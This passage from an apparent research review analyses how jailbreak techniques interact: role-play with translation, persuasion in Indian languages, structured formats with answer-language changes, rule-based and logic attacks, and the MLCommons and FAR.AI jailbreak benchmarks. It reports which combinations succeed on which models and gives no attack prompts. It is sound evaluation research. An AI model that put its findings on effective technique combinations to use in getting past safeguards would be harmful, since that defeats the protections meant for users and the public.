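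All these figures come from prompts that kept the role-play framing in English and put only the request in another language. When Deng and colleagues translated the framing as well, ChatGPT's average violation rate fell from 80.92% to 58.66%, which changes the contrast from −0.7 to −23.0 points. The combination was now weaker than the English framing alone. The rate fell most in low-resource languages, and Deng and colleagues suggest that the model no longer fully understood the framing. Two testers could get very different results for "role-play in Swahili" if one translated the whole prompt and the other only the request.

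Someone who can try several languages succeeds much more often than these averages suggest, because different languages succeed on different requests. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the nine languages for 79% of framed requests, compared with 27% of plain ones. These rates can't be used directly in the interaction contrast because they allow nine attempts per request, while the English cells allow only one.

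Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *A Cross-Language Investigation into Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, tested seven role-play framings in nine languages, again translating only the request. They used later versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and several Vicuna models, which are small open-weight chatbots. The framings raised violation rates on every model except GPT-4. Less-resourced languages still tended to have higher rates with a framing, but the differences were not large. If language matters less with a framing than without one, the two shifts are subadditive. The oldest Vicuna models answered nearly every plain request in every language, so the shifts could hardly be anything but subadditive on those models.

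Translation alone is now much less effective against large commercial models, as Marx and Dunaiski's single requests showed. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* reported rates of at most 8% on GPT-4o and 6% on Claude Sonnet 4 across ten languages, although Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, still reached 54% in Bengali. When translation barely changes the rate for plain requests, the translated and untranslated rates for those requests nearly cancel in the formula, so the sign of the interaction depends on whether translation raises or lowers the rate for framed requests.

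### Persuasion in four Indian languages

*IndicSafeEval* tested persuasive framings more recently. A model rewrote 300 harmful requests using six strategies, such as appealing to logic or citing an authority, and Google Translate translated the results into Bengali, Hindi, Marathi and Punjabi. Persuasion raised the average violation rate across these languages by 31.6 points on Gemma3-4B, 39.1 on Qwen3-8B and 11.0 on Llama-3.1-8B.

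The increases look like evidence that persuasion and language are a dangerous combination, but persuasion raised the rate even more in English. Averaging the detailed English results over the six strategies gives increases of 46.4, 40.2 and 40.3 points. These are the four cells for each model:

| Model | English, plain | English, persuasive | Indian languages, plain | Indian languages, persuasive | Contrast (points) |
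|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 39.0% | 85.4% | 42.3% | 73.9% | −14.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.7% | 77.9% | 38.4% | 77.5% | −1.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.0% | 67.3% | 58.3% | 69.2% | −29.4 |

The effects of the two shifts roughly add on Qwen3-8B, where language makes almost no difference. On Gemma3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, the combined effect is clearly smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The combined rates are lower even than those predicted by multiplying refusal rates, which would give 86% for Gemma3-4B and 81% for Llama-3.1-8B.

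Llama-3.1-8B had little room for reinforcement because its plain rate in the Indian languages was already so high that adding the separate effects predicts 98.5%. Some topics also leave little room on any model. For example, all three models answered more than 90% of plain English requests about political lobbying, which many people would not consider harmful. But the pattern remains when the comparison covers only illegal activity, malware and physical harm, where plain English rates average between 7% and 14%, with contrasts of about −19, −7 and −30 points.

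Punjabi accounts for most of the effect on Gemma3-4B. The model gave harmful answers to 61% of plain requests in Punjabi and 64% of persuasive ones. Persuasion therefore added only 3 points, compared with 39 to 42 in the other three languages. Without Punjabi, Gemma's contrast would be about −5.

Some zeros in the Llama-3.1-8B results may be missing data. Persuasive requests for financial advice have a rate of exactly 0% in seven combinations of strategy and language, all in Bengali or Hindi, although plain requests on that topic reached 60% and 77% in those languages. Replacing these zeros with 70% would raise the model's average by only 2 points, so they can't explain the −29.

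### The language of the answer

A test can change the language of the request, the answer or both. Most tests change both at once, because models usually reply in the language of the request. *IndicSafeEval* includes a small test that changed only the answer, by adding an instruction to answer persuasive Punjabi requests in English. It used 30 requests about illegal activity, each written in six versions with different persuasion strategies. The instruction raised the overall rate from 68.89% to 82.22%, with increases of 3 to 23 points across the six strategies.

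The rates without the instruction match those for Gemma3-4B, whose rate was 88.9% for persuasive requests in English on the same topic. The gap between English and Punjabi was therefore 20 points, and changing only the language of the answer reduced it by 13 points. Most of the apparent safety in Punjabi came from the language of the answer, at least for this topic and model.

The simplest explanation is that the model writes better in English. Across all topics, 16% of its answers to persuasive Punjabi requests were neither clear refusals nor violations, so better writing alone could produce a rise of this size. The instruction may also have made the model more willing to comply. Refusal rates with and without the instruction would help distinguish the two explanations, but *IndicSafeEval* reports only violation rates for this test.

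The interaction between persuasion and Punjabi can't be recalculated for English answers, because the test did not include plain Punjabi requests with an instruction to answer in English. The rate for those requests might rise too. Testing all three changes would require eight cells, one for each combination of persuasion (with or without), request language and answer language. The tester would also have to check the language of each answer, since models don't always reply in the expected one. In one example from *IndicSafeEval*, a model answered a Punjabi request in Telugu.

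### A structured format and a missing cell

Addagada (2026), in *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound*, changed only the language of the answer. This pilot by an independent researcher tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, both since superseded. It framed each request in a structured format in which the model has to complete missing data instead of answering a question. The format and the request stayed in English, but an added instruction required the completed entry to be in Spanish, Hindi or Arabic.

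Each cell contained 30 requests, either general harmful ones from HarmBench or requests for help with financial crime. The table gives the violation rates and, in brackets, the highest possible interaction contrasts in points, which are explained below.

| Model and requests | Plain, English | Format, English | Format, Spanish | Format, Hindi | Format, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite, general | 3.4% | 80.0% | 72.4% (−4.2) | 46.7% (−29.9) | 56.7% (−19.9) |
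| Flash, general | 0.0% | 89.7% | 83.3% (−6.4) | 73.3% (−16.4) | 69.0% (−20.7) |
| Flash-Lite, financial | 6.7% | 96.7% | 90.0% (0.0) | 69.0% (−21.0) | 100.0% (+10.0) |
| Flash, financial | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.1% (−37.9) | 60.0% (−40.0) | 33.3% (−66.7) |

The format raised the rate in English from almost nothing to between 80% and 100%. Asking for another language then lowered it in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Addagada concludes that the two weaknesses do not compound.

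One of the four cells is missing from every comparison, because Addagada ran plain requests only in English. Without the rate for plain requests answered in Arabic, for instance, the contrast for Arabic can't be calculated. It can still be bounded. Let p10 be the rate for the format in English and p01 the missing rate. A violation rate can't be negative, so the contrast is highest when p01 is zero and can't exceed

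(p11 − p10) + p00

For Flash on financial requests in Arabic, this is (33.3 − 100) + 0 = −66.7 points. Because the plain English rate was 0%, the contrast is at least as negative as the observed fall. If the missing cell, plain requests answered in Arabic, had a violation rate of 5%, the contrast would be −71.7 points.

By this calculation, the measured rates imply a negative contrast in 10 of the 12 comparisons and leave the other two undetermined. Flash-Lite's financial results are slightly higher in Arabic than in English, but the contrast would be positive only if the missing rate were below 10%.

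This kind of bound can show that two shifts are subadditive, but not that they are superadditive. If a combination has a larger effect than the only shift tested alone, the untested shift may account for the whole difference. *IndicSafeEval* has this problem for Sarvam-M, a model designed for Indian languages. Its average violation rate for persuasive requests was about 50% in English and 70% in the Indian languages. Persuasion and language might reinforce each other, but plain requests might show the same 20-point difference, and the study has no results for plain requests to this model.

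Small samples make the bounds in the table less certain than they look. Zero violations in 30 plain requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But the fall in Arabic from 100% (95% interval 88% to 100%) to 33% (19% to 51%) is too large to be chance. Even if the true rates lay at the least favourable ends of all three intervals, the bound would be about −26 points.

The evidence for a general pattern is weaker. Addagada reports a sign test (p ≈ 0.003) that treats the 12 comparisons as independent. But each English rate serves as the baseline for three comparisons, so one unusually high English result would make all three other languages look safer. The comparisons form only four separate groups. The average rate for the three other languages is lower than the English rate in all four, which would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

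A check of 222 answers found that 77% were in the requested language. The main exception was Flash on financial requests, where 78% to 89% of the answers that should have been in Spanish or Arabic were in English. Poor Arabic therefore can't be the main cause of the largest fall in the study. Addagada suggests that the language instruction prompted more refusals in this case, and that poorer answers explain the falls elsewhere. This is plausible, since a model that refuses an English prompt may well do so in English, but a separate count of refusals would show whether it is correct.

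Other structured formats may behave differently. *IndicJR* (2026) found that attacks in a structured format succeeded almost every time on open-weight models in nearly all the South Asian languages it tested. Attacks on commercial models succeeded less often. When success rates are close to 100% in every language, it is hard to tell whether language makes the format more or less effective.

### Room left to rise

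The clearest evidence that the starting point affects the sign comes from *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, which has all the cells needed for six models, ten languages and two attacks. Neither attack is a role-play. One combines rules against refusing with a string of characters tuned to make GPT-4o comply, and the other rewrites the request as a logical expression. On 200 HarmBench requests, averaging the contrasts over the nine languages other than English gives these results:

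| Model | Rules attack, English rate | Average contrast (points) | Logic attack, English rate | Average contrast (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | +28.8 | 6% | +8.1 |
| GPT-4o | 15% | +13.7 | 61% | −4.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5% | +12.7 | 66.5% | −25.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.5% | −36.7 | 74% | −47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99% | −25.9 | 80% | −39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | −21.6 | 59.5% | −23.4 |

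The average contrast is positive in all four cases where the attack succeeded on less than half of the English requests and negative in all eight where it succeeded on more. All 12 averages have the same signs on 520 AdvBench requests, although an English success rate of half no longer exactly separates the positive cases from the negative ones.

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since an attack success rate that is already high in English can't rise much before reaching 100%. This helps explain why persuasion and the structured format, which were very effective in English, combined poorly with other languages.

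The rules attack failed on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but worked in Turkish. In English, the model gave harmful answers to 6% of plain requests and to none with the attack. In Turkish, the figures were 5% and 44%, a contrast of +45 points. A tester who tried the attack only in English and translation only on plain requests would have seen no increase in harmful answers. The contrast was +50 points on the AdvBench requests, so the result doesn't depend on one set of requests.

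The 100% ceiling on violation rates can't explain the most negative results, however. On Llama 3.1 8B, the violation rate was 54% for plain requests in Bengali and 74% for the logic attack in English, but only 30.5% for the logic attack in Bengali, a contrast of −91.5 points. Even if the combination had reached 100%, the contrast would have been −22, so most of the gap comes from the combination producing fewer violations than either shift alone. The model may have struggled to interpret logical expressions containing Bengali words. On a general-knowledge test, it answered 66% of questions correctly in English and 40% in Bengali.

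Small contrasts for the logic attack mean little, because its success depends heavily on the exact words in the logical expression. Replacing them with synonyms changed GPT-4o's violation rate by 15.5 points in English and 30 points in Telugu. The average contrast of −4 could easily have been positive with different wording.

### What the judge rewards

The choice of judge can change which single shifts look strong. When Nguyen and colleagues tried low-resource-language attacks on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen3, the success rate was 3% with a Qwen3 judge but 63% with a classifier trained to detect successful attacks. For persuasion, the order was reversed, with 53% for the Qwen3 judge and 7% for the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues note that they would need independent labels for individual answers to tell which judge was wrong. A study that combined persuasion with a change of language could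 therefore reach different conclusions about their interaction depending on which judge it used.

The studies in this section also used different standards for a violation. Deng and colleagues counted an answer as unsafe if it contained harmful content or directly addressed the harmful request. Addagada also required it to be specific and usable. A vague answer in poor Hindi could therefore count as a violation under Deng's standard but not Addagada's, which makes subadditivity more likely under Addagada's. Addagada checked the results with a second judge from another company, and the two judges agreed on 93% of 377 answers. Both applied the same standard, though, so their agreement doesn't show what results a looser standard would give.

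Low violation rates in low-resource languages are particularly hard to interpret on small models. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) found higher violation rates in Chinese and Italian than in Bengali and Swahili, and attributed the low rates in languages such as Swahili mainly to incoherent writing. A strong framing can't make a model write a usable answer in a language it can't write coherently, so combining the framing with that language will tend to look subadditive even if the model never refuses.

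In *IndicSafeEval*, whether Llama-3.1-8B appears safer in Hindi or Punjabi depends on the cut-off for a violation. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only scores of 4 or 5 counted as violations. For persuasive requests, this gives a violation rate of 72% in Hindi and 65% in Punjabi. But the model clearly refused only 3% of the Punjabi requests, compared with 15% of the Hindi ones. Another 25% of the Punjabi answers scored 3, meaning the model partly complied. Counting 3s as violations too would raise the rate to 90% in Punjabi and 80% in Hindi, making Punjabi appear less safe. Recalculating the interaction with this looser cut-off would also require the share of 3s for plain requests and for English.

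## Matched tests of combined disturbances in robot policies

Most refusal studies report one violation rate per condition. Fu and colleagues, for example, used the same 100 requests in every condition but reported only the share of safe answers in each. Readers can't tell whether the requests that failed under a combined shift had also failed under a single one. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) ask whether a robot policy's robustness to combined disturbances can be inferred from tests of single ones, and they follow every test case through every condition.

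The robots are simulated arms controlled by *vision-language-action policies*, models that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. The tests measure whether the arm completes its task, not whether a model refuses. Confusion therefore makes a robot fail but lowers a chat model's violation rate. Combined disturbances may not affect refusals in the same direction as they affect robots, but refusal researchers can use the same counting method.

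### The same case in seven conditions

Sawada and Kasahara's benchmark, LIBERO-CTRL, has six axes of disturbance: camera position, lighting, the arm's starting pose, image quality, how accurately the arm carries out commands, and the wording of the instruction. They tested six policies, ranging from 0.68 million to 7.5 billion parameters, at three levels of severity. When only the camera's horizontal angle is disturbed, the camera turns by about 7 degrees at the mild level and 28 at the severe level.

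The test set has 40 tasks with 10 starting layouts each, or 400 configurations. Each configuration has its own fixed setting for each of the six disturbances. At each severity, a policy attempts the configuration once under each disturbance alone and once under all six together. The combined run uses the same camera position, lighting and other settings as the single runs, so any difference in outcome can't come from a different layout or a stronger disturbance. An equivalent test for refusals would apply one fixed translation and one fixed role-play text to each request, separately and together, and save every outcome.

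### Three success rates and two gaps

Sawada and Kasahara compare three quantities:

- S_indep is the success rate predicted by multiplying the six single-disturbance success rates.
- S_conj is the share of configurations that succeed in all six single runs.
- S_sim is the share that succeed when all six disturbances are present at once.

The gap between the multiplied prediction and the actual combined rate then splits into two parts:

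S_sim − S_indep = (S_conj − S_indep) + (S_sim − S_conj) = D + I

D measures how far the failures under single disturbances overlap. Suppose 75% of configurations succeed under each of two disturbances. Multiplying the two rates gives an expected pass rate of 56% for both tests. If the same quarter fails under both, 75% pass both and D is about +19 points. If two different quarters fail, only 50% pass both and D is about −6 points. A tester can calculate D without combining the disturbances. I is the change caused by combining them, so measuring it requires the seventh run.

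D was positive at all three severities for the five policies in the main comparison of the three rates. Some layouts may be hard even without a disturbance, which could make D positive even if the disturbances don't exploit a common weakness. OpenVLA-OFT, one of the larger policies, succeeds on 96.7% of undisturbed runs. If it always failed on the same 3.3% and no disturbance had any effect, multiplying six rates of 96.7% would predict 81.8%, and D would be about +15 points. Its measured D at mild severity was +4.6 points.

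Without matched outcomes, researchers can measure only the total gap between predicted and actual success rates. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 pairs of disturbances on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 runs per condition. For all 15 pairs, the success rate was lower than the product of the two single-disturbance rates. For example, 57.3% of runs succeeded when the camera was changed and 85.8% when the background was changed. These rates predict 49.1% success with both changes, but the actual rate was 37.7%.

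Fei and colleagues conclude that the disturbances make each other worse, but this depends on the scale, as it does for refusals. When calculated with the policy's undisturbed success rate of 97.1%, the interaction contrast in failure rates is positive for seven pairs and negative for the other eight. It is most negative for camera position and starting pose, where the combined loss is about 20 percentage points smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

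In *VLA-GAUGE*, a newer benchmark of 12 policies, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that the mean robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as their chosen combinations went from one category of disturbance to three. Scores would fall this way even if the effects simply added. Their retraining experiment bears more directly on the difference between single and combined disturbances. Training the policy π0.5 on examples of one combination raised its score under that combination by 31.8 points, while training it on single disturbances raised the score by 10.9. Part of that advantage may arise because the combined examples were closer to the test scenarios in other ways.

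### Changes that cancel out

Sawada and Kasahara count two kinds of changed outcome. An *emergent failure* is a configuration that succeeds under each disturbance alone but fails under all six together. A *compensated success* is one that fails under at least one disturbance alone but succeeds under all six together. I equals the rate of compensated successes minus the rate of emergent failures, so the two can cancel and leave I near zero even when many outcomes change.

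These are the rates for five combinations of policy and severity, as shares of the 400 configurations:

| Policy and severity | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | All changed outcomes | I (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, medium | 13.5% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 |
| UniVLA, mild | 16.5% | 12.5% | 29.0% | −4.0 |
| VLA-JEPA, mild | 9.75% | 8.75% | 18.5% | −1.0 |
| π0.5, medium | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.5% | −7.0 |
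| VLA-JEPA, medium | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.5% | −11.0 |

In the first three rows, the 95% interval for I includes zero. For UniVLA, comparing only the share of configurations that passed every single-disturbance test with the combined success rate would show no clear difference, although 116 of its 400 configurations changed outcome. The difference may still not be small, because UniVLA's interval runs from −10 to +2.25 points. The interval excluded zero in 10 of the 18 combinations of policy and severity.

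For VLA-JEPA at mild severity, 39 of the 52 failures under all six disturbances combined (75%) were emergent, meaning that the configuration had passed the tests of all six disturbances individually. This share is high partly because 352 of the 400 configurations passed all the individual tests. The individual tests still helped predict combined failures, since the combined run failed for 11% of those 352 configurations (39) and 27% of the other 48 (13).

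The counts are also less informative when success rates are near 0% or 100%. PredVLA, the smallest policy, failed so often when the instruction was reworded that its combined success rate never exceeded 1.2%. At most 1.25% of its outcomes changed, because almost no configuration had passed all the single-disturbance tests and could still fail the combined one. The combined run also always includes all six disturbances, so it can't show which two or three of them caused an emergent failure.

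### Ten requests and two shifts

The same count works for refusals. In this invented example, two models receive ten harmful requests in four conditions, and the table lists the requests that draw a violation:

| Condition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | none | none |
| Translation alone | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| Role-play alone | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Both | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6 |

Both models have violation rates of 0% with neither shift, 20% with each shift alone and 40% with both. The two increases add exactly, so the interaction contrast is zero for both models. The three refusal quantities are also the same for both models. Multiplying the refusal rates predicts that 64% of requests will be refused under both shifts. In the tests, 60% of requests were refused under both shifts when each was applied separately, and 60% were refused when the shifts were combined. D is therefore −4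 points and I is zero.

For model A, the combined shifts cause violations only on requests that already caused them under a single shift. For model B, requests 5 and 6 are emergent failures, and requests 2 and 4 are the reverse, since the model answers them under one shift but refuses them under both together. Four of its ten outcomes have changed. A developer who fixed the weak spots found in single-shift tests would address every combined violation on model A but miss half of them on model B.

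Studies of refusals rarely report enough data for this count. Totals like those in *Jailbroken* give just a minimum for the number of requests that failed only under the combination, and they can't show how many changed in the other direction.

### Random variation between runs

The example assumes that a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose instead that the model answers a certain request half the time under translation, that role-play has no effect on it, and that the model also answers half the time when the two shifts are combined. Combining the shifts adds nothing. But if the tester collects one answer per condition, the request will look like an emergent failure a quarter of the time (refused in translation, answered under both) and like a compensated success another quarter of the time (answered in translation, refused under both). Half of such requests would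 seem to change outcome, and the two kinds of change would almost cancel out.

Three of the robot policies (π0.5, SmolVLA and VLA-JEPA) choose their movements partly at random, so Sawada and Kasahara repeated all 8,400 disturbed runs for each of them. The rate of emergent failures changed by at most 2.25 points and the rate of compensated successes by at most 2.75. They take this as evidence that randomness doesn't explain the pattern. But stable rates aren't enough to show this, because the coin-toss request would also produce rates of about 25% for both every time. It would be stronger evidence if the same configurations changed outcome in both rounds, but they don't report whether that happened.

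OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA don't choose movements at random, so random choice can't explain their figures of 27.25% and 29.0%, although tiny numerical differences might still change the outcome of a borderline run. A clearly negative I is also hard to attribute to chance. If the combination were no harder than the worst single disturbance, random variation would produce at least as many compensated successes as emergent failures, since six single runs give a policy six chances to fail. In the repeat, VLA-JEPA's imbalance at medium severity remained, while the smaller one for π0.5 shrank from −7 to −3 points.

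Re-running matters at least as much for refusals. In *SafeStart*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) ran a Qwen1.5 model in a faster mode that uses less of its network and counted the verdicts that changed in either direction on 472 matched harmful requests. On plain requests, 28 verdicts changed, although the violation rate stayed the same. Running the unmodified model a second time changed only 9, so the faster mode probably had a real effect on some requests.

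When the request was hidden among unrelated tasks, the faster mode changed 141 verdicts (30%), almost equally in both directions. That is close to the largest result for robots in which the changes cancelled out. But two runs of the unmodified model disagreed on 103 requests, so most of the apparent change was probably ordinary variation between runs. Without the second run, the 141 changes could have been mistaken for a large hidden effect.

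Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues set the model to always choose the most likely next word, which should make its answers repeatable. But the way a server groups requests can slightly alter the arithmetic, which can change one word and then the rest of the answer. Zhang and colleagues used the same setting and found that only 12% to 58% of responses repeated exactly. Between 1.0% and 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed, but the changes nearly cancelled out, so they barely affected the averages.

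Responses vary more when the model picks words partly at random, to a degree set by its *temperature*. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each request was run with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed, and a judge labeled each response as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, 5% to 12% did, partly because the judge was inconsistent. The variation was concentrated in borderline topics, especially requests for copyrighted text.

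On Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1, a single answer matched the label based on repeated answers 90.3% of the time. Identifying an emergent failure requires at least three labels, one for each single shift and one for the combination. If errors are independent, all three are right only about 74% of the time. At temperature zero, the figure is about 96%. Larsen recommends one answer per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

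Repeated answers can also show whether a particular emergent failure is real. If the combination is no more likely to cause a violation than the worse single shift, a request can look like an emergent failure at most 25% of the time, as in the coin-toss case. It is therefore very unlikely to look like one in eight of ten complete repeats by chance.

For estimates of the average effect, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates variation between answers to the same question from variation due to the choice of questions. Comparing conditions question by question removes much of the second kind, and averaging several answers to each question reduces the first. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, doing both cut the smallest detectable difference between two typical models from 11 points to between 2 and 4. Repeated answers can't make up for a narrow set of requests,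 though, because even a hundred answers to each of ten requests describe only those ten.

A tester may also want to know whether a condition changes refusals in particular or makes all answers less stable. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) uses ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control. Processing requests in batches changed 0.51% of safety verdicts and 0.14% of verdicts on the ordinary questions.

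These comparisons all depend on keeping the individual results. Sawada and Kasahara published the outcome of each run. Zhang and colleagues sent the same 100 harmful requests in encoded and plain form, but they saved individual verdicts only for the encoded requests and totals for the plain ones, so they could not compare the two forms request by request.

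## Two benchmarks: one technique per prompt, and techniques combined

Two large public tests from 2026 differ in whether they combine techniques. MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains shared AI benchmarks, applies one technique to each harmful request, while FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, builds each test prompt from several. Measuring an interaction between two techniques requires results with neither, with each alone, and with both together. MLCommons doesn't publish results for combined techniques, and FAR.AI doesn't publish them for single techniques.

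### One technique per prompt

In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then rewritten with known techniques. The requests cover 11 hazards, such as violent crime, hate and privacy, with 24 for each. Every test is a single text message with no prior conversation. The team ran twelve techniques but analysed only eleven, because a limitation of its automated judge affected the twelfth.

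The main measure is the *Resilience Gap*, the share of safe answers to plain requests minus the share of safe answers to rewritten ones. It equals the rise in the violation rate, so it corresponds to p10 − p00 in a four-cell table. Across all models and techniques, the violation rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points.

MLCommons sorts techniques into eight categories according to how they get past a model's safeguards. Each technique goes into exactly one category, the one that matches its dominant mechanism. The table compares the average violation rates that Maple and colleagues report by category with the overall rate for plain requests:

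| Category | Violation rate | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and templates | 35.7% | +24.6 |
| Wrappers and schemas (structured formats) | 32.8% | +21.7 |
| Encoding, direct override and two kinds of perturbation | 12.0% to 14.9% | +0.9 to +3.8 |

Because the requests are matched and the same judge scores both forms, a rise in the violation rate can't come from a change of topic or scoring standard. Because every technique has one label, a developer can also see that framings and structured formats raised the violation rate far more than changes to the characters did.

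However, the category averages are based on only eleven techniques in seven categories, so at least three categories have just one. Maple and colleagues also chose the settings for each technique by trying several on three models and keeping the most successful. Two of the three were small models, and one of those, Qwen2.5-7B, was also among the eight in the benchmark. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this overlap may have inflated Qwen's gap. Using two small models may also have favoured settings that work on small models generally.

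That matters because model size seems to make a large difference. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points. The overall average was 7.57, so the five larger models must have averaged slightly below zero. Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 all gave fewer harmful answers to rewritten requests than to plain ones, and GPT-OSS 120B had a gap of only 3.3 points. MLCommons doesn't publish category results for individual models, so readers can't tell whether role-play worked on all eight or mainly on the small ones.

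A negative gap may mean that the model failed to understand the rewritten request, that the judge misread the answer, or that the model recognised the technique and refused because of it, whatever the request was. Maple and colleagues can't distinguish these explanations with their data. The low rate for encoding is ambiguous in the same way, and they suggest that it may be low because models couldn't decode the text.

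Testing harmless requests as well would help show whether a model can tell them from harmful ones or is refusing indiscriminately. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) introduces an index that scores models on both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones of the same type. It also tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. To explain a negative gap, though, a tester would have to rewrite the harmless requests with the same techniques as the harmful ones.

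### How much the judge's errors matter

MLCommons measured its judge's errors against 859 human-labelled answers. The judge missed 16.4% of the harmful answers and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. A judge that flagged 37.9% of safe answers would report a violation rate of at least 37.9%, even for a model that never gave a harmful answer. The reported rates are 11.08% and 18.65%, so the judge must have flagged a smaller share of safe answers on the benchmark than in the labelled set. That share is unknown, so the error rates can't be used to correct the results.

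A judge's errors distort the measured difference between two conditions even when they occur equally often in both. Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones. A true rise of 10 points then appears as 8.5 points, because each additional point raises the measured rate by only 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 points. Errors that vary with the technique are worse, since they can change the ranking of the categories. Encoded or oddly formatted answers are the most likely to cause such errors.

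The plain violation rate isn't typical of harmful requests in general either. Maple and colleagues kept only requests that had drawn an answer judged unsafe from at least two of 12 screening models, and favoured those that most models had handled safely. All 24 requests about violent crime passed this screen, yet the eight benchmark models gave harmful answers to them only 1.56% of the time. The screening models may have been weaker, or the judge may have mistaken some of their safe answers for unsafe ones.

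### The same techniques, different hazards

Maple and colleagues call hazards and techniques "complementary and orthogonal", meaning that a tester can apply any technique to any hazard. The labels do combine freely in this way, but the size of the effect still depends on the hazard:

| Hazard | Gap (points) | Plain | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | +15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | +14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
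| Non-violent crimes | +11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Hate | +4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | +2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | +1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The gaps are averages over all eleven techniques. If each technique had the same effect on every hazard, the averages would be the same for every hazard, so some techniques must work better on some hazards than on others.

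With hazard and rewriting as the two factors, the interaction contrast between violent crimes and sexual content is 15.11 − (−2.64) = 17.75 points. Its standard error would be about 3 points if all the answers were independent. The real error is larger because the same 24 requests recur across models and techniques, but even an error of about 6 points would leave the contrast clearly above zero. Comparing the two most extreme hazards in the table somewhat exaggerates the difference.

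Maple and colleagues point out that a hazard with a high plain rate has less room to rise. This explains little of the difference, since a hazard that starts at 20% could still rise by 80 points. The difference also remains when measured in log-odds. Rewriting multiplied the odds of a violation by almost 13 for violent crimes and by 0.84 for sexual content.

The negative gap by itself is weak evidence that techniques make requests for sexual content safer. The plain rate comes from 192 answers (24 requests to eight models), so the gap has a standard error of at least about 3 points, and the true effect could well be zero.

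The rates for rewritten prompts are also much closer together across hazards than the rates for plain ones. Maple and colleagues explain this by saying that models refuse plain requests about violence or weapons most reliably, so a technique that hides the request has more refusals to remove. The judge may instead have flagged a similar share of unusual-looking answers whatever the hazard, which would also pull the rates together. To settle this, people would have to label answers to both plain and rewritten prompts for several hazards.

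### What a single label leaves out

No test prompt deliberately combines techniques from two categories, so the benchmark can't show whether role-play and encoding reinforce each other. Their separate rates, which average 35.7% for role-play and are at most 14.9% for encoding, don't help much in predicting the combined rate. If the two increases over the baseline added, the combined rate would be at most about 39.5%, but earlier studies found rates far above such sums for some pairs and far below for others. The benchmark also leaves out multi-turn conversations, so it doesn't test what happens when a user persists after a refusal.

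The single-category rule can also hide combinations. If a technique puts a role-play inside a structured format, MLCommons files it under whichever mechanism dominates, and any contribution from the other mechanism counts towards the dominant category's average. Since the exact techniques are secret, outsiders can't check how often this happens.

Combining techniques may be common. In *SoK: PIAtlas*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) classified thousands of prompt injections, which are pieces of text that try to override the instructions of an application built on a language model. They found that most combined several techniques, so they allowed more than one label per attack. Prompt injections have different aims from the requests in MLCommons' benchmark, though the two share many techniques. Using several labels would let researchers see which mechanisms occur together, but counts are easier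 to reproduce with a single label.

### Techniques combined on purpose

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes FAR.AI's test. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 harmful requests in each of these five domains. The team collected 67 building blocks, mostly from public sources. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, 21 add something to the prompt, 17 transform the text or convert it to another medium, and 6 are fixed follow-up messages.

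Each test prompt has one block of the first kind, any number of additions, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. The 21 additions alone can be combined in about two million ways, and all the blocks together give more than 100 million valid combinations. The test allows only one transformation per prompt because models often can't read text that has gone through several. It therefore never combines a translation with an encoding, although it can combine either with a framing.

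Timm and colleagues sampled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester assembled another 500 by hand. They called a combination a *universal jailbreak* if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain. These are the numbers they found:

| Model | Random (of 1,000) | Expert (of 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77.0%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
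| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

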